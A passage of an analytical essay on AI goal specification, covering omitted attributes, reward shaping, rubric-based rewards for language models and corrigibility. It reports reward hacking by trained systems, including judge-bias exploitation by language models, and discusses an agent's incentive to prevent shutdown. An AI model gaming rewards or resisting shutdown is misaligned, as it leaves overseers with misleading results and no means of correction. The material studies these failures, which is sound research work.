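| 99.9999 | 0.0001 | −4.6 | 10.0 |

In the logarithmic column, value falls without limit as $b$ approaches zero, and most of the loss in the table comes at the end. Raising $a$ from 50 to 99 lowers value by 3.2. Raising it by the last unit or so increases the proxy by only about 1% but lowers value by another 9.2. A designer who stopped at 90 would have seen a large gain in the proxy and a modest loss in everything else.

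With square roots, the same search on the same proxy loses less than 30% of the value, however far the search goes. Both functions have diminishing returns, but only the logarithm falls without limit as $b$ approaches zero. The logarithm therefore suits necessities such as food or air, while the square root suits things that people would miss but could live without. This means that leaving something out of a specification is most dangerous when that thing is a necessity.

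Early results can also mislead. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell describe a content recommender whose designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. The designers put only revenue and engagement in the proxy because the others are harder to measure. Total utility rises at first, levels off and then drops below where it started. The same eventually happens whichever two attributes the proxy includes.

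This result supports long specifications less than it may appear to. The theorem applies to a proxy that omits one attribute in a thousand just as it does to one that omits 999. Adding terms reduces the number of things that can go wrong through neglect, but safety is guaranteed only when the proxy includes every attribute.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell propose two other remedies. If the machine can hold every omitted attribute constant, improving a suitable proxy also improves what the person wants. The other remedy is to let the person replace the proxy at regular intervals. If the machine might destroy an omitted attribute for a tiny gain in the proxy, the person can't guarantee a better result than they would get by switching it off immediately. But if the machine wastes nothing and changes the world slowly enough, the person can secure steady improvement by always naming the attributes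 where a little more would matter most.

Combining both remedies can produce the best division of goods with a proxy that never includes more than two of them. Suppose three goods start at 10, 30 and 60 units and the person values them at $\ln a + \ln b + \ln c$, which comes to 9.80. The person asks the machine to balance only the scarcest and most plentiful goods and leave the middle one alone. The new division is 35, 30 and 35, worth 10.51, when the best possible is 10.52. Repeating the step with a new pair each time leads to the best division. If the machine had been free to use the middle good, it would have used it all up under the same first proxy.

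In the model, a short goal can do well if people keep revising it and the machine leaves alone whatever the goal doesn't mention. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell acknowledge that both are hard, because the machine would have to recognise a long list of things that nobody has specified. Marklund and colleagues place the paper among those that propose limiting optimisation power. That fits the table, where a machine that stopped at 90 would have left the person only slightly worse off.

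This danger is probably smaller in practice than in the model, where every attribute competes with every other. A company that wants output may look after its workers' health because healthy workers produce more, but only until it finds a cheaper way to get the output. Yudkowsky makes a similar argument about freedom and happiness.

### Why behaviour alone doesn't reveal values

If a list of people's values would be too long to write down, a machine might instead infer the values from what people do. Many sets of values fit the same behaviour, so the machine would need a way to choose among them. Scientists commonly choose the simplest explanation that fits, but Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, argue that choosing this way doesn't identify the right values.

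Armstrong and Mindermann explain a person's behaviour with a reward $R$, which is what the person wants, and a planner $p$, which is how the person turns wants into actions, including mistakes and biases. A pair fits if $p(R) = \pi$, where $\pi$ is what the person would do in every situation. They assume, in the machine's favour, that it already knows $\pi$ perfectly, so further observation can't help it.

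Take a woman who drinks tea every morning and sometimes forgets to buy milk. A reasonable explanation is that she likes tea with milk and has an imperfect memory. These explanations fit equally well:

- She wants nothing, and her planner produces her actual behaviour whatever she wants.
- She plans perfectly, and all she wants is to do exactly what she does at each moment, including forgetting the milk.
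- She hates everything she does, and her planner always picks the worst option.

A machine that adopted the last explanation would try to keep her away from tea. Yet all three are about as simple as an explanation can be. Any explanation that fits must contain enough information to reproduce her behaviour, and a short program can build each of these three from that behaviour. Even the reasonable explanation has a counterpart of nearly the same length that reverses both what she wants and how she plans. The two reversals cancel, so the resulting behaviour is the same.

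An explanation's simplicity depends on the language used to measure it, and Armstrong and Mindermann concede that a contrived language could make the reasonable explanation the shortest. They prove their result for languages in which basic operations, such as reversing a reward, need only a short program. They argue, but don't prove, that the reasonable explanation is considerably longer than the absurd alternatives, because it has to include precise facts about human error. In one experiment, for instance, the last digits of people's social security numbers influenced how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of a person's values would have to separate such effects from what the person wants.

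They propose adding what they call normative assumptions, which are beliefs about what people are likely to want and what counts as a mistake. People use such assumptions whenever they decide a friend forgot the milk by accident. Asking the woman about her preferences doesn't avoid the problem, because her answers are also behaviour, and the machine needs a reason to treat them as accurate. The assumptions may be short, but a specification without any is too simple to distinguish her values from their opposite.

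### How fragile is value?

The AI-risk researcher Katja Grace doubts that a small error in a specification would mean losing nearly everything. She observes that the usual examples come from one writer imagining what another might forget, such as consciousness or boredom. A hundred people working for a hundred years might come much closer to a correct specification, and machine learning might do better still. Someone describing a face by hand could forget the nostrils, but a system trained on many pictures of faces rarely makes that kind of mistake.

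The logarithmic example supports part of her case. Suppose the designers include both goods but give $a$ nine times the weight of $b$. The machine then chooses 90 of $a$ and 10 of $b$, and the value falls only from 7.8 to 6.8, whereas leaving out a good can destroy all the value. Whether value is fragile therefore depends on which errors are likely, and learned descriptions may be less likely to leave something out entirely. But they may have other faults that a system searching for high scores could exploit, even if ordinary tests never revealed them.

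Grace also questions the assumption that a machine would take control abruptly and keep its first set of values forever. If AI systems instead gain influence gradually and people can keep modifying them, the outcome depends on whether those corrections keep pace with the systems' influence. She regards this as an empirical question, and it remains unsettled. Her doubts weaken the argument that a slightly wrong goal would lead to a worthless outcome, though they don't show that a short goal is enough.

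### Knowing what people value and acting on it

Matthew Barnett (2023), in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, argues that language models have made part of the problem easier than MIRI expected. He distinguishes between a system understanding human values, providing a function people can use to judge how good an outcome is, and being motivated to bring good outcomes about. Understanding alone doesn't provide the function, since a system that understands human values could lie or stay silent.

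GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, generally gave reasonable answers when people asked whether something was right or wrong, and it usually did what they meant instead of what they literally said. Barnett thought it was on the way to providing the function in question, one that judges outcomes about as well as an ordinary person and that others can consult. He also thought that because values are complex, designers should let a machine learn them instead of writing them out by hand, but that this complexity is little evidence of whether alignment is hard.

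Yudkowsky replied in the comments that he had never expected a superintelligence to have trouble predicting human judgements. He thinks the difficulty is getting human values into a system's preferences, rather than into its predictions. Complexity makes this harder because there is more to get exactly right. In 2024 he added a note to the essay about wishes, saying that it is about how much information a machine's goals must contain, regardless of what the machine can predict.

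Barnett answered that he had never accused anyone of expecting machines to misunderstand people. Part of this dispute is about what MIRI's researchers used to believe, but whether the function reduces the work matters more here. One commenter summarised Barnett's idea as a very short piece of code that calls GPT and asks it what's good. Another objected that "dial a random number and ask whoever answers" is just as short and solves nothing. The reply was that a stranger on the phone is slow and knows nothing about the decision, while a language model can be part of the system that makes it.

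That reply is good advice, but it doesn't show that the system would follow it. The agent in Monster Gridworld had a correct reward and still learned to collect shields, so a good scoring function doesn't guarantee a good learned goal. However, a commenter on Barnett's post asked how anyone could know that GPT-4 only predicts human preferences and has none of its own. Another, Vojta Kovarik, thought that current models do care about people's preferences, but asked whether they still would under much stronger optimisation. He said he would change his mind if users could not trick models into breaking their rules, even without separate filters.

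### Where the complexity goes

A person who tells a firefighter "get my mother out safely" uses five words and gets a competent rescue. The firefighter supplies the rest. Description length makes this precise. If $V$ is a full account of the relevant values and $M$ is what the listener already knows, then, up to a small constant,

$$K(V) \le K(M) + K(V \mid M)$$

where $K(V \mid M)$ is the length of the shortest description of $V$ for a listener who has $M$. The five words may be enough for that last term. The total is as large as ever, but most of it has moved from the instruction into the listener.

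For a language model, $M$ is what training has produced. If it distinguishes a million concepts, about 20 bits are enough to pick out any one of them, however complex. This is why Barnett can accept that values are complex and still expect a short instruction to work. A specification as brief as a one-sentence constitution also relies on the model already having the concepts it refers to.

A specification this short can go wrong because 20 bits are also enough to pick out neighbouring concepts. "Safe", "what people call safe" and "what looks safe to the person giving the score" agree in most situations. A commenter on Barnett's post argued that, for a system with a good model of the world, what matters is which goal is simplest to express in terms of that model while still performing well in training. That goal may be one of the neighbouring concepts. Yudkowsky raises a related worry about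 learned values, which is that the examples may never include a case where some important distinction makes a difference.

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield describe a similar transfer in law, where parties sometimes leave a contract incomplete on purpose and expect a court with better information to fill the gap. The outcome then depends on how the court reads the contract. Developers who write "safely" in a specification rely in the same way on the system's learned concept of safety.

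Designers can test what the system has learned "safely" to mean by using cases where similar concepts give different answers, such as a rescue that looks perfect on camera while the mother inhales smoke out of view. If the system prefers that rescue, it has learned the wrong meaning, and the designers need more training examples or a longer instruction.

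## What happens when a reward is built from many terms?

Designers who find that a reward leaves something out usually add another term. The standard way to combine terms is a weighted sum:

$$R = w_1 r_1 + w_2 r_2 + \dots + w_n r_n$$

Each $r_i$ measures one thing, such as distance covered or energy used, and its weight $w_i$ sets how much that thing counts. Each new term needs a definition and a weight, and it also adds a trade-off with every other term, because the ratio of two weights is an exchange rate. Suppose a warehouse robot earns 1 point for each parcel it delivers, loses 0.2 for each unit of energy it uses and loses 10 for each collision. Whoever chose those numbers also decided that avoiding one collision is worth ten parcels or fifty units of energy.

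A reward with six terms has fifteen exchange rates between pairs of terms, but the designer can choose only five of them freely, and those five determine the other ten. Raising one term's weight to correct one rate also changes the four other rates involving that term.

The right weight can also vary from task to task. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, trained the language model GPT-2 on human ratings, with a penalty for drifting away from the original model. They set the penalty's weight, $\beta$, at 0.1 for summaries of news articles and 0.03 for summaries of Reddit posts. A single weight had to suit the penalty's three purposes. The penalty kept the outputs varied, kept the model within the range where the learned score was reliable, and in the writing tasks kept the text coherent, which the raters had not been asked to judge.

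Terms can conflict even when each one is right. *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* (2025) points out that when the reward includes a drift penalty, a model trained close to its optimum can make bad outputs rarer only by lowering its average reward.

### Three rewards that went wrong

Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, wanted a simulated cyclist to stay upright and reach a distant goal. An untrained rider almost never reaches such a goal by luck, so a reward given only on arrival would have taught it very little. They therefore added a reward for moving towards the goal, but at first they didn't penalize moving away. The cyclist learned to ride in circles, earning points on the half of each circle that brought it closer and losing none on the other half, so it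 could collect points forever without arriving.

Researchers call an extra reward of this kind, which is there to guide learning, a shaping reward. A robot arm built from several of them appears in Popov, Heess and colleagues (2017), in *Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation*. The arm, also simulated, had to pick up one Lego brick and stack it on another. The reward had three fixed steps:

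| State of the task | Reward |
|---|---|
| Fingers close to the first brick | 0.125 |
| First brick at least 3 cm above the table | 0.25 |
| Bricks stacked | 1 |

Two more terms increased smoothly, one as the fingers approached the first brick and the other as the held brick approached its place on the second. With the stacking reward alone, the arm never learned the task. Adding the grasping reward taught it to grasp, but slowly. Adding the reaching reward made it grasp sooner, but it still didn't stack. The arm learned the whole task only with all the terms.

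Popov and colleagues also ran into several failures while designing the terms. In one, the arm gripped the brick in a way that made stacking impossible. In another, it held on to the brick, because letting go would end the grasping reward before the stacking reward began. Suppose letting go permanently ends the grasping reward of 0.25 per step, and leads with probability $q$ to a stacked pair that gives 1 per step. Letting go then gives more reward on average only if $q$ is above 0.25, and an arm that is still learning to stack will usually succeed less often than that.

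In the best-known failure, the arm flipped the brick instead of lifting it because the code calculated the grasping reward from the wrong reference point on the brick. Popov and colleagues don't name the point, but people who retell the story usually say it was the underside, which rises when a brick turns over.

They also found that the stacking reward was enough by itself when they started each training run partway along a successful attempt by an arm that could already do the task. The extra terms had made up for a lack of useful experience, which the better starting positions supplied.

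The third case is the sign error that Ziegler and colleagues made while training GPT-2 to continue stories in a positive and happy style. They meant to maximise

$$r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\rho(y \mid x)}$$

where $r$ is the learned rating and the second term is the penalty for drifting from the original model $\rho$. During a rewrite of the code, somebody introduced a bug that reversed the sign of the reward. That alone would normally produce gibberish, because the model would earn points for drifting away from ordinary text. But the same bug also reversed the sign of the penalty, so the two reversals cancelled there and the penalty worked as intended. In effect, training maximised

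$$-r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\rho(y \mid x)}$$

Training therefore pushed the model toward the worst-rated text that was still fluent. Raters had instructions to rate sexually explicit continuations very low, so the model soon wrote only such text, even when the prompt was innocent. Ziegler and colleagues were asleep while the model trained, so they noticed the problem only after training had finished. They suggest that letting any rater halt training, as workers can stop a Toyota assembly line by pulling a cord, would have prevented this.

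This common-cause failure was unusual because the second reversal made the first more harmful. If only one sign had been wrong, the output would have been useless and obviously broken. Instead, the penalty still worked and kept the text readable, and a sensible rule for raters determined which readable text would be rated worst.

### A bonus that cannot change the goal

The bicycle reward had a fault that a designer can rule out in advance. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, traced some well-known shaping bugs to bonuses of the wrong form and identified a form that is safe. The designer gives every state $s$ a number $\Phi(s)$, called its potential, such as minus the distance to the goal. Moving from state $s$ to state $s'$ then earns the bonus

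$$F(s,s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

Here $\gamma$ is the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 that makes a reward $t$ steps away count only $\gamma^t$ as much as one now. Over a path through the states $s_0, s_1, \dots, s_T$, the discounted bonuses add up to

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^t\left[\gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\right] = \gamma^T\,\Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0)$$

The sum telescopes because every potential in the middle appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. If $\gamma$ is below 1 and the path never ends, the term $\gamma^T\Phi(s_T)$ shrinks to zero and only $-\Phi(s_0)$ remains. That amount depends only on where the system starts, not on what it does. The bonus therefore changes $V^\pi(s)$, the expected total reward of a policy $\pi$ from state $s$, to $V^\pi(s) - \Phi(s)$. The value of every policy from a given state shifts by the same amount, so the best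 policy doesn't change.

Suppose the cyclist is 100 metres from the goal, $\gamma$ is 0.99, and the potential is minus the distance. Standing still earns a bonus of $0.99 \times (-100) + 100 = 1$ at every step, which over an endless run adds up to a discounted total of 100. Leaping straight to the goal earns 100 at once and nothing afterwards. Riding in circles forever also comes to 100, because the rider now loses on the way out what it gained on the way in. The total bonus is the same in all three cases, so only the original reward affects which is best.

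The guarantee has conditions:

- The potential depends only on the state, and the bonus uses the same discount factor as the task.
- The task has a finite set of states, as Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, sets out in slides on the theorem. This also keeps the potential from growing without limit.
- If $\gamma$ equals 1, every run has to end, and the potential must have the same value wherever it can end, usually zero. Otherwise $\Phi(s_T)$ remains in the sum, and the system gains by finishing in a state with a high potential. The same thing can happen when a designer cuts training runs off at a time limit.

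Ng and colleagues also proved a converse, that adding a bonus of any other form makes a worse policy score highest in at least one task. Such a bonus may still be harmless in a particular task, but the designer needs to know something about that task to be sure.

Potential-based bonuses are an exception to the idea that each added part is another way to get the goal wrong. A badly chosen potential can slow learning and waste exploration (Brown University slides, 2024), but it leaves the best policy unchanged. Wiewiora's *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* explains why the effect is so limited. A learner that receives the bonus makes the same updates as one that receives no bonus but starts with the potentials as its first estimates of how good each state is, and further experience can correct those estimates.

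That protection covers only the best policy, and a system that stops learning early may never reach it. It also preserves any mistake in the original reward. It doesn't help with terms meant to change behaviour, such as a penalty for energy use, because a bonus that can't alter the best policy can't make it use less energy. According to *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards*, robotics researchers have mostly relied on ordinary shaping terms.

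### How experts choose the numbers

Most designers adjust a reward until the system does what they want. In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) surveyed 24 experts in reinforcement learning and found that 92% had designed their latest reward by trial and error.

They then watched 30 people do it in one-hour sessions. All had studied or used reinforcement learning, and 17 were doctoral students. Each had to train an agent in a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. The agent can eat only when it isn't thirsty, and at each step it has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty. Its task is to spend as many of 200 steps as possible without being hungry. Participants chose four reward numbers, one for each combination of hungry or fed and thirsty or not, as well as the learning algorithm and its settings.

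Participants could have used a correct reward that gave 1 point whenever the agent was fed and 0 whenever it was hungry. Every available algorithm could learn from it, yet 97% of participants used a more complex one, and 53% submitted a reward that failed to encode the task. Most of the rewards worked when the food and water were close together, and the errors appeared when they were in opposite corners.

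One participant in a study by Booth and colleagues gave a reward of −1 for being hungry and thirsty, 0.3 for hungry but not thirsty, −0.35 for fed but thirsty, and 1 for fed and not thirsty. Under this reward, the best policy is to stand at the water and drink forever, even though the ranking of the four states looks reasonable. Drinking earns a steady 0.3 per step. If the food is nine steps away, the agent has only a 39% chance of reaching it without becoming thirsty, and once thirsty, it loses a point at every hungry step until it gets back to the water. In the study, 83% of participants reasoned by ranking the states, while only 30% mentioned that rewards accumulate.

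Trial and error also fitted rewards to the algorithm that participants were using. Booth and colleagues looked at the 22 participants who had tried several rewards and submitted one that worked in the easiest layouts. They retrained agents on all of these participants' rewards with three standard algorithms. For 15 of the 22 (68%), a discarded reward did much better than the final choice with at least one algorithm. One participant abandoned a reward that scored about 138,000 with a standard algorithm and submitted one that scored about 1,000.

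This definition of overfitting is broad, since a participant may never have intended to use the algorithm that exposed the problem. But a separate experiment supports the same conclusion. Booth and colleagues ranked 5,196 rewards by how well agents learned the task from them, then changed the discount factor from 0.99 to 0.8 and ranked them again. The two rankings correlated at only 0.07.

Everyone in the study worked with the same four numbers in the same small world, so we can't tell from it whether longer rewards fail more often. But if trained people can be misled when working with only four numbers, a designer who tunes twenty weights by watching the results has good reason to worry about being misled too.

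### Why a patch can move the problem

After a failure, designers often add a patch, a part meant to block that failure. The system then tends to find the closest thing to its old behaviour that the patch doesn't cover, which Yudkowsky calls the "nearest unblocked strategy".

Suppose the best honest strategy scores 7, but a faulty term in the reward overrates a family of bad strategies, which score 10, 9.9, 9.8 and so on. If the designer blocks the first, the second becomes the highest scorer, and it is probably very similar because it scores well for the same reason. Blocking them one at a time takes thirty patches before the honest strategy scores highest. Correcting the faulty term could bring all their scores below 7 at once.

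With a penalty for riding in circles, the cyclist could still earn reward by riding in figures of eight. Penalizing movement away from the goal deals with the cause, because a route that ends where it started then earns nothing.

*Exploring the RL problem*, a tutorial for the robot simulator Isaac Sim, has an example in which the designer changes how the reward terms combine. Small wheeled robots have to drive in a commanded direction. The first reward adds a term for forward speed to a term for facing the right way, so a robot can earn one while neglecting the other. The tutorial compares this to a logical "or" and recommends multiplying the terms to get an "and". The robots then learn faster, but when the command points behind them, they drive there in reverse. Their forward speed and alignment are both negative, so the product is positive and rewards them for reversing, which the sum didn't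 do. The tutorial says this may be acceptable for these robots.

A patch may also work at first and fail later. Manheim (2018), in *Multiparty Dynamics and Failure Modes for Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence*, describes a system that obeys its constraints until it has enough optimisation power to find a way around them. Passing today's tests is therefore weak evidence of how a stronger successor will behave.

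Testing a learned reward on ordinary data has a similar weakness. *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (2025) proves that a sufficiently low average error limits how much worse the resulting policy can be than the best one. But an error that looks low may not be low enough, because training moves the system towards behaviour that was rare in the test data.

Patches do sometimes work. Popov and colleagues corrected their reward terms after each surprise, and the final arm stacked the bricks from 95.5% of 1,000 random starts. The arm had few ways to earn reward without doing the task, its designers could see each one on video, and it didn't become more capable after they had finished the corrections.

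### Does a finer rubric reduce exploitation?

Many recent composite rewards for language models are rubrics, which are weighted checklists. For a medical question, a rubric might check whether the answer mentions a drug interaction and whether it says when to seek urgent care. A second language model, the judge, marks each item. In *Rubric Dropout* (2026), the reward is the total weight of the items the judge marks as satisfied, divided by the total weight of all items. This is the weighted sum again, scaled to run from 0 to 1.

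Splitting a rubric into more criteria limits how much a system can gain from any one mistake by the judge. Undeserved credit on one criterion adds 0.2 to the reward if there are five equal criteria, but only 0.02 if there are fifty. This doesn't help if the judge has a bias that affects every criterion, such as a bias toward confident language. A system that exploits the bias gains just as much from fifty small criteria as from five large ones. Anything the rubric leaves out also still has a weight of zero, no matter how many criteria the rubric has.

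How much a bias matters also depends on whether the system finds it. In ordinary training, several biases act at once, and researchers can't easily tell which one the model is exploiting. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, therefore put known biases into the judge and watch for when exploitation begins. They compare biases by how easily a model discovers them and how much it can exploit them. Dividing a rubric into finer criteria could give the model more chances to discover a bias but reduce what it gains from exploiting each criterion.

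The clearest evidence that exploitation can move from one weakness to another comes from *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026). Using a stronger judge during training reduced the number of criteria that the model got credit for without satisfying them. A panel of three leading models then compared the trained model with the original on medical prompts. Judges using the rubric preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts, but judges without it preferred the original on 78.4%. If both figures cover the same prompts, the trained model won by the rubric and lost on general quality on at least 64% of them. The stronger judge reduced one kind of exploitation but left the gaps in the rubric open, which is again the problem of omitted attributes.

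Judges without a rubric have their own tastes and may overlook medical details that the rubric rightly rewards, so some of the disagreement could come from the rubric working as intended. But such cases would have to be very common to explain a reversal on most of the prompts.

Ziegler and colleagues had run into a milder form of the problem in 2019, with human raters. Their instructions for rating news summaries told raters to penalise inaccuracy but didn't mention copying. As an unintended result, the trained model copied whole sentences 98% of the time, and raters preferred its summaries to human-written ones for 84% of articles. Copying did help with accuracy. In a check of 30 of the model's summaries, 29 were accurate, compared with at most 20 for the models that were trained on human-written summaries and paraphrased more.

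Other methods try to make a given rubric harder to exploit. *Rubric Dropout* removes a random subset of the criteria at every training step. With equal weights and a fixed number of criteria removed, the average reward over many steps equals the reward from the full rubric. Any benefit must then come from how the model learns, because the goal is the same on average, and dropping criteria can't supply one that was missing. *RubricArmor* (2026) lists another common defence, which is to train several reward models and combine their scores. Using the lowest score protects against one model's mistakes to the extent that the other models make different ones.

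*RubricArmor* argues that defences applied during training leave a rubric's defects in place, so it repairs the rubric before training begins. It also mentions a benchmark that tests rubrics on adversarial answers to impossible tasks. If a rubric gives high marks to an answer that can't be right, its designers learn about the gap before a model can exploit it.

Whether a finer rubric seems to help can depend on how developers measure exploitation. *Rubric Dropout* has two judges grade each answer, the one used in training and a stronger one from a different model family. It measures, among other things, the share of criteria that the first judge accepts and the second rejects. This share might well fall when a developer splits vague criteria into precise ones. But both judges use the same rubric, so they can agree perfectly on an answer that is bad in a way the rubric doesn't cover. To catch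 that, the developer also needs a comparison by judges who haven't seen the rubric.

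## What does writing a scheme out in full reveal?

A designer who replaces a vague instruction with a precise one usually faces new questions. Suppose an airline changes its AI assistant's instruction from "treat customers fairly" to "compensate anyone who arrives more than three hours late". The airline now has to decide whether three hours is the right limit, whether bad weather is an excuse, and what "arrives" means. The vague instruction also left the assistant with decisions to make, so the longer rule did not create all of these questions.

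A detail reveals a problem if the same question would have to be settled once the vague version was running, and creates the problem otherwise. An assistant that merely tries to be fair still has to decide whether a forty-minute delay deserves compensation, so the three-hour rule reveals that question. But the assistant never has to decide exactly when a plane arrives. The EU's Court of Justice had to decide that in 2014, because a flight had touched down 2 hours 58 minutes late and opened its doors 3 hours 3 minutes late. The court ruled that a plane arrives when a door opens. Those five minutes mattered only because of the three-hour line, which also lets passengers predict whether they will be compensated.

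Some added parts raise no new questions. *Toward Robust Legal Text Formalization into Defeasible Deontic Logic using LLMs* (2025) re-examined a formal version of a code on handling customer complaints and counted 52 rules in sections where an earlier team had reported 36. For one clause, the reference version has three rules where language models typically wrote six, but six narrow rules can express the same requirement as three broader ones.

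### One speed limit, 52 programs

In *Do Robots Dream of Electric Laws?* (2013), Lisa Shay, Woodrow Hartzog and two colleagues tested how much a simple law leaves to interpretation. They recorded a car's speed over an hour-long commute and gave the data to 52 programmers. Each programmer, working alone, wrote a program to detect speeding and issue mock tickets. According to Practical Ethics' *Strict-ish liability?*, some programs issued no tickets, while others issued one for every sensor reading above the limit.

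The programmers had to decide whether a run of readings above the limit was one offence or many, and whether a longer run was a worse offence. They also had to decide how much leeway to give. Hills had pushed the car over the limit even with its cruise control set correctly, and police officers usually tolerate driving 5 to 10 miles per hour over it, as Ars Technica (2013) notes in *Four academics conduct an "experiment in the law as algorithm"*.

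By the test above, writing the code revealed the question of leeway, since officers answer it every day. But continuous recording created the question of whether 600 readings make 600 offences, which an officer with a speed gun never has to ask because they take only one reading.

Some of the programmers worked from a written specification that a computer scientist and an attorney had checked for accuracy. Shay and her colleagues recommend such specifications, together with rigorous testing, because programmers otherwise make widely different assumptions, and the finished code applies those assumptions to everyone.

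The test doesn't account for when the question is answered. An officer who stops a speeding driver may learn that there is a sick child in the back seat before deciding what to do. A program has to contain its answer in advance, as Hartzog, Conti and colleagues (2015) point out in *Inefficiently Automated Law Enforcement*. Writing a precise rule can therefore reveal a question that was always there and still lead to a worse answer, because the rule's author knew less about the case than someone deciding on the spot. *From Legal Contracts to Legal Calculi* (2022) similarly argues that some ambiguity in contracts helps people apply the law properly to each case, and that programmers who remove it when writing contracts as software replace it with their own interpretation.

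In *Large Language Models as Fiduciaries*, Nay (2023) proposes giving AI systems legal standards instead of detailed rules. One such standard is fiduciary duty, which requires a financial adviser, for example, to act in the client's interest. Nay built questions about this duty from US court opinions and tested language models on them. OpenAI's latest model at the time answered 78% correctly, while a model from 2020 got 27%, which was worse than guessing. A standard lets the system answer hard questions when it has the facts, but the designers then depend on how the system understands the standard.

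Detail is most useful when an institution is already making choices that nobody has examined. *Grading Executable Legal Rules Against Independent Records* (2026) mentions earlier work in which turning housing-benefit law into code uncovered a series of interpretive "micro-choices". A benefits office has to make those choices whether or not anyone writes them down.

### Bostrom's composite instruction

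In chapter 13 of *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed an unusually careful goal for a very capable AI. The AI should choose, from the acts morally permissible for it, one that humanity's coherent extrapolated volition would prefer. It should shut itself down in a controlled way under any of several conditions, including if part of the instruction has no clear meaning or if moral realism, the view that there are moral facts independent of anyone's opinion, is false. Finally, it should follow the intended meaning of the whole instruction.

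Counting each of the conditions for shutdown separately, the instruction has eight parts:

| | Part | How it could fail | What guards it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Keep to permissible acts | The AI's idea of "permissible" is too loose or too strict | Part 2, if it is too loose |
| 2 | Do what extrapolated volition prefers | The extrapolation goes wrong | Part 1 |
| 3 | Shut down if a term has no clear meaning | The AI finds a clear but wrong meaning | Part 8 |
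| 4 | Shut down if the makers were radically confused about the meaning | The AI shares their confusion | Part 8 |
| 5 | Shut down if moral realism is false | The AI gets the philosophy wrong | Part 3, to some extent |
| 6 | Shut down if making the AI was itself impermissible | The AI's idea of "permissible" is wrong | Nothing separate |
| 7 | Carry out a controlled shutdown | Stopping does harm, or part of the system keeps running | Part 8, to some extent |
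| 8 | Follow the intended meaning | The AI misjudges what the makers intended | Nothing |

The strongest protection comes from combining permissibility with extrapolated volition. The AI does something terrible only if it wrongly judges the act permissible and wrongly concludes that people would prefer it. But one system makes both judgements, probably using the same learned ideas about people, so a single misunderstanding could make both judgements wrong. A mistake about the intended meaning could do similar damage, because three of the other parts rely on part 8 for protection and no part protects part 8 itself.

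The shutdown conditions protect against confusion better than against error, because an AI with a definite but mistaken idea of what is permissible has no reason to stop. The conditions also make the system less useful. Someone who thinks moral realism has a 60% chance of being true should expect an AI that judges the matter correctly to shut down at least 40% of the time.

Bostrom's detail either reveals the question of moral realism or creates it, depending on which vague version it is compared with. A machine told to "do what is morally right" would have to work out whether anything is morally right, so the clause on realism reveals a problem that was already there. But a machine told to "do what people would want" need not settle that question, so adding a test of permissibility creates the problem. Bostrom had a reason to add the test, since what people would want might be wrong. He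 asked for permissible acts instead of the morally best one because the best act might demand enormous sacrifices from humanity.

### The clauses of extrapolated volition

Coherent extrapolated volition fits into three words, but it is a scheme with many parts of its own. In 2004 Yudkowsky defined it, in what he called poetic terms, as what we would wish for under a series of conditions:

- **If we knew more.** In his example, Fred wants a diamond and picks box A, not knowing that it is in box B. Giving Fred box B serves his wish. But somebody has to decide which facts the imagined Fred learns, and some facts might change what he cares about.
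- **If we thought faster.** The imagined people can reason for much longer. After the equivalent of a thousand years, their conclusions may be wiser than ours, or merely strange.
- **If we were more the people we wished we were.** This works well for a smoker who wishes he had no craving for cigarettes. It works less well for a man who wishes he were more ruthless.
- **If we had grown up farther together.** The machine has to imagine how people would influence one another, and must first decide who belongs to the group.
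- **Where our wishes agree.** The machine needs a standard for how much agreement is enough and how much strong feelings count. Yudkowsky wanted it to be easier to block an agreement than to create one.
- **Extrapolated and interpreted as we wish.** People's wishes about the method are part of what the method has to find out. The designers must therefore choose a starting procedure, and different procedures might each conclude that people would have chosen them.

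A machine told only to "do what people want" would also face several of these problems. It would have to decide how to handle mistaken beliefs, disagreements and wishes that people would rather not have. It wouldn't have to imagine how humanity might have grown up farther together, so the clause that requires this adds a question. But without that clause, the machine would work from people's present quarrels and prejudices.

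Requiring people's wishes to agree protects against some errors in the other clauses. If the machine misjudges what a few people would want, their supposed wishes are unlikely to match everyone else's, so it probably won't act on them. An error in the method is more dangerous because it affects everyone. Suppose the procedure for imagining people as faster thinkers tends to make them all indifferent to suffering. Their wishes would then agree more closely, and the machine would mistake the shared error for consensus.

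Yudkowsky also listed three warning signs: "spread", when a person's extrapolated wishes become unpredictable; "muddle", when those wishes contradict one another; and "distance", how hard it would be to explain the result to the person as they are now. Only distance would give much warning of the shared error.

### "Let us switch it off"

If extrapolation fails, Bostrom's instruction relies on shutdown as a last resort. Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, show how much the idea of shutdown contains. They call an AI system corrigible if it cooperates with its makers' attempts to correct it, and they examine the simplest case, in which the makers have a button that should turn the system off. Their agent chooses a first action, observes whether anyone has pressed the button, and then chooses a second action. It always maximises the expected value of a utility function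 $U$, which has to meet five requirements:

1. The agent shuts down if someone presses the button.
2. It has no incentive to prevent a press.
3. It has no incentive to cause one.
4. Any new agents or subsystems it builds also obey the button.
5. Otherwise, it pursues its ordinary goal, $U_N$.

Soares and colleagues first try giving the agent $U_N$ if nobody presses the button and a fixed reward for shutting down if somebody does. Suppose the ordinary goal is worth 10 and there is a 50% chance of a press. At a cost of 1 to its ordinary goal, the agent can lower that chance to 10% or raise it to 90%. Its expected utility is then:

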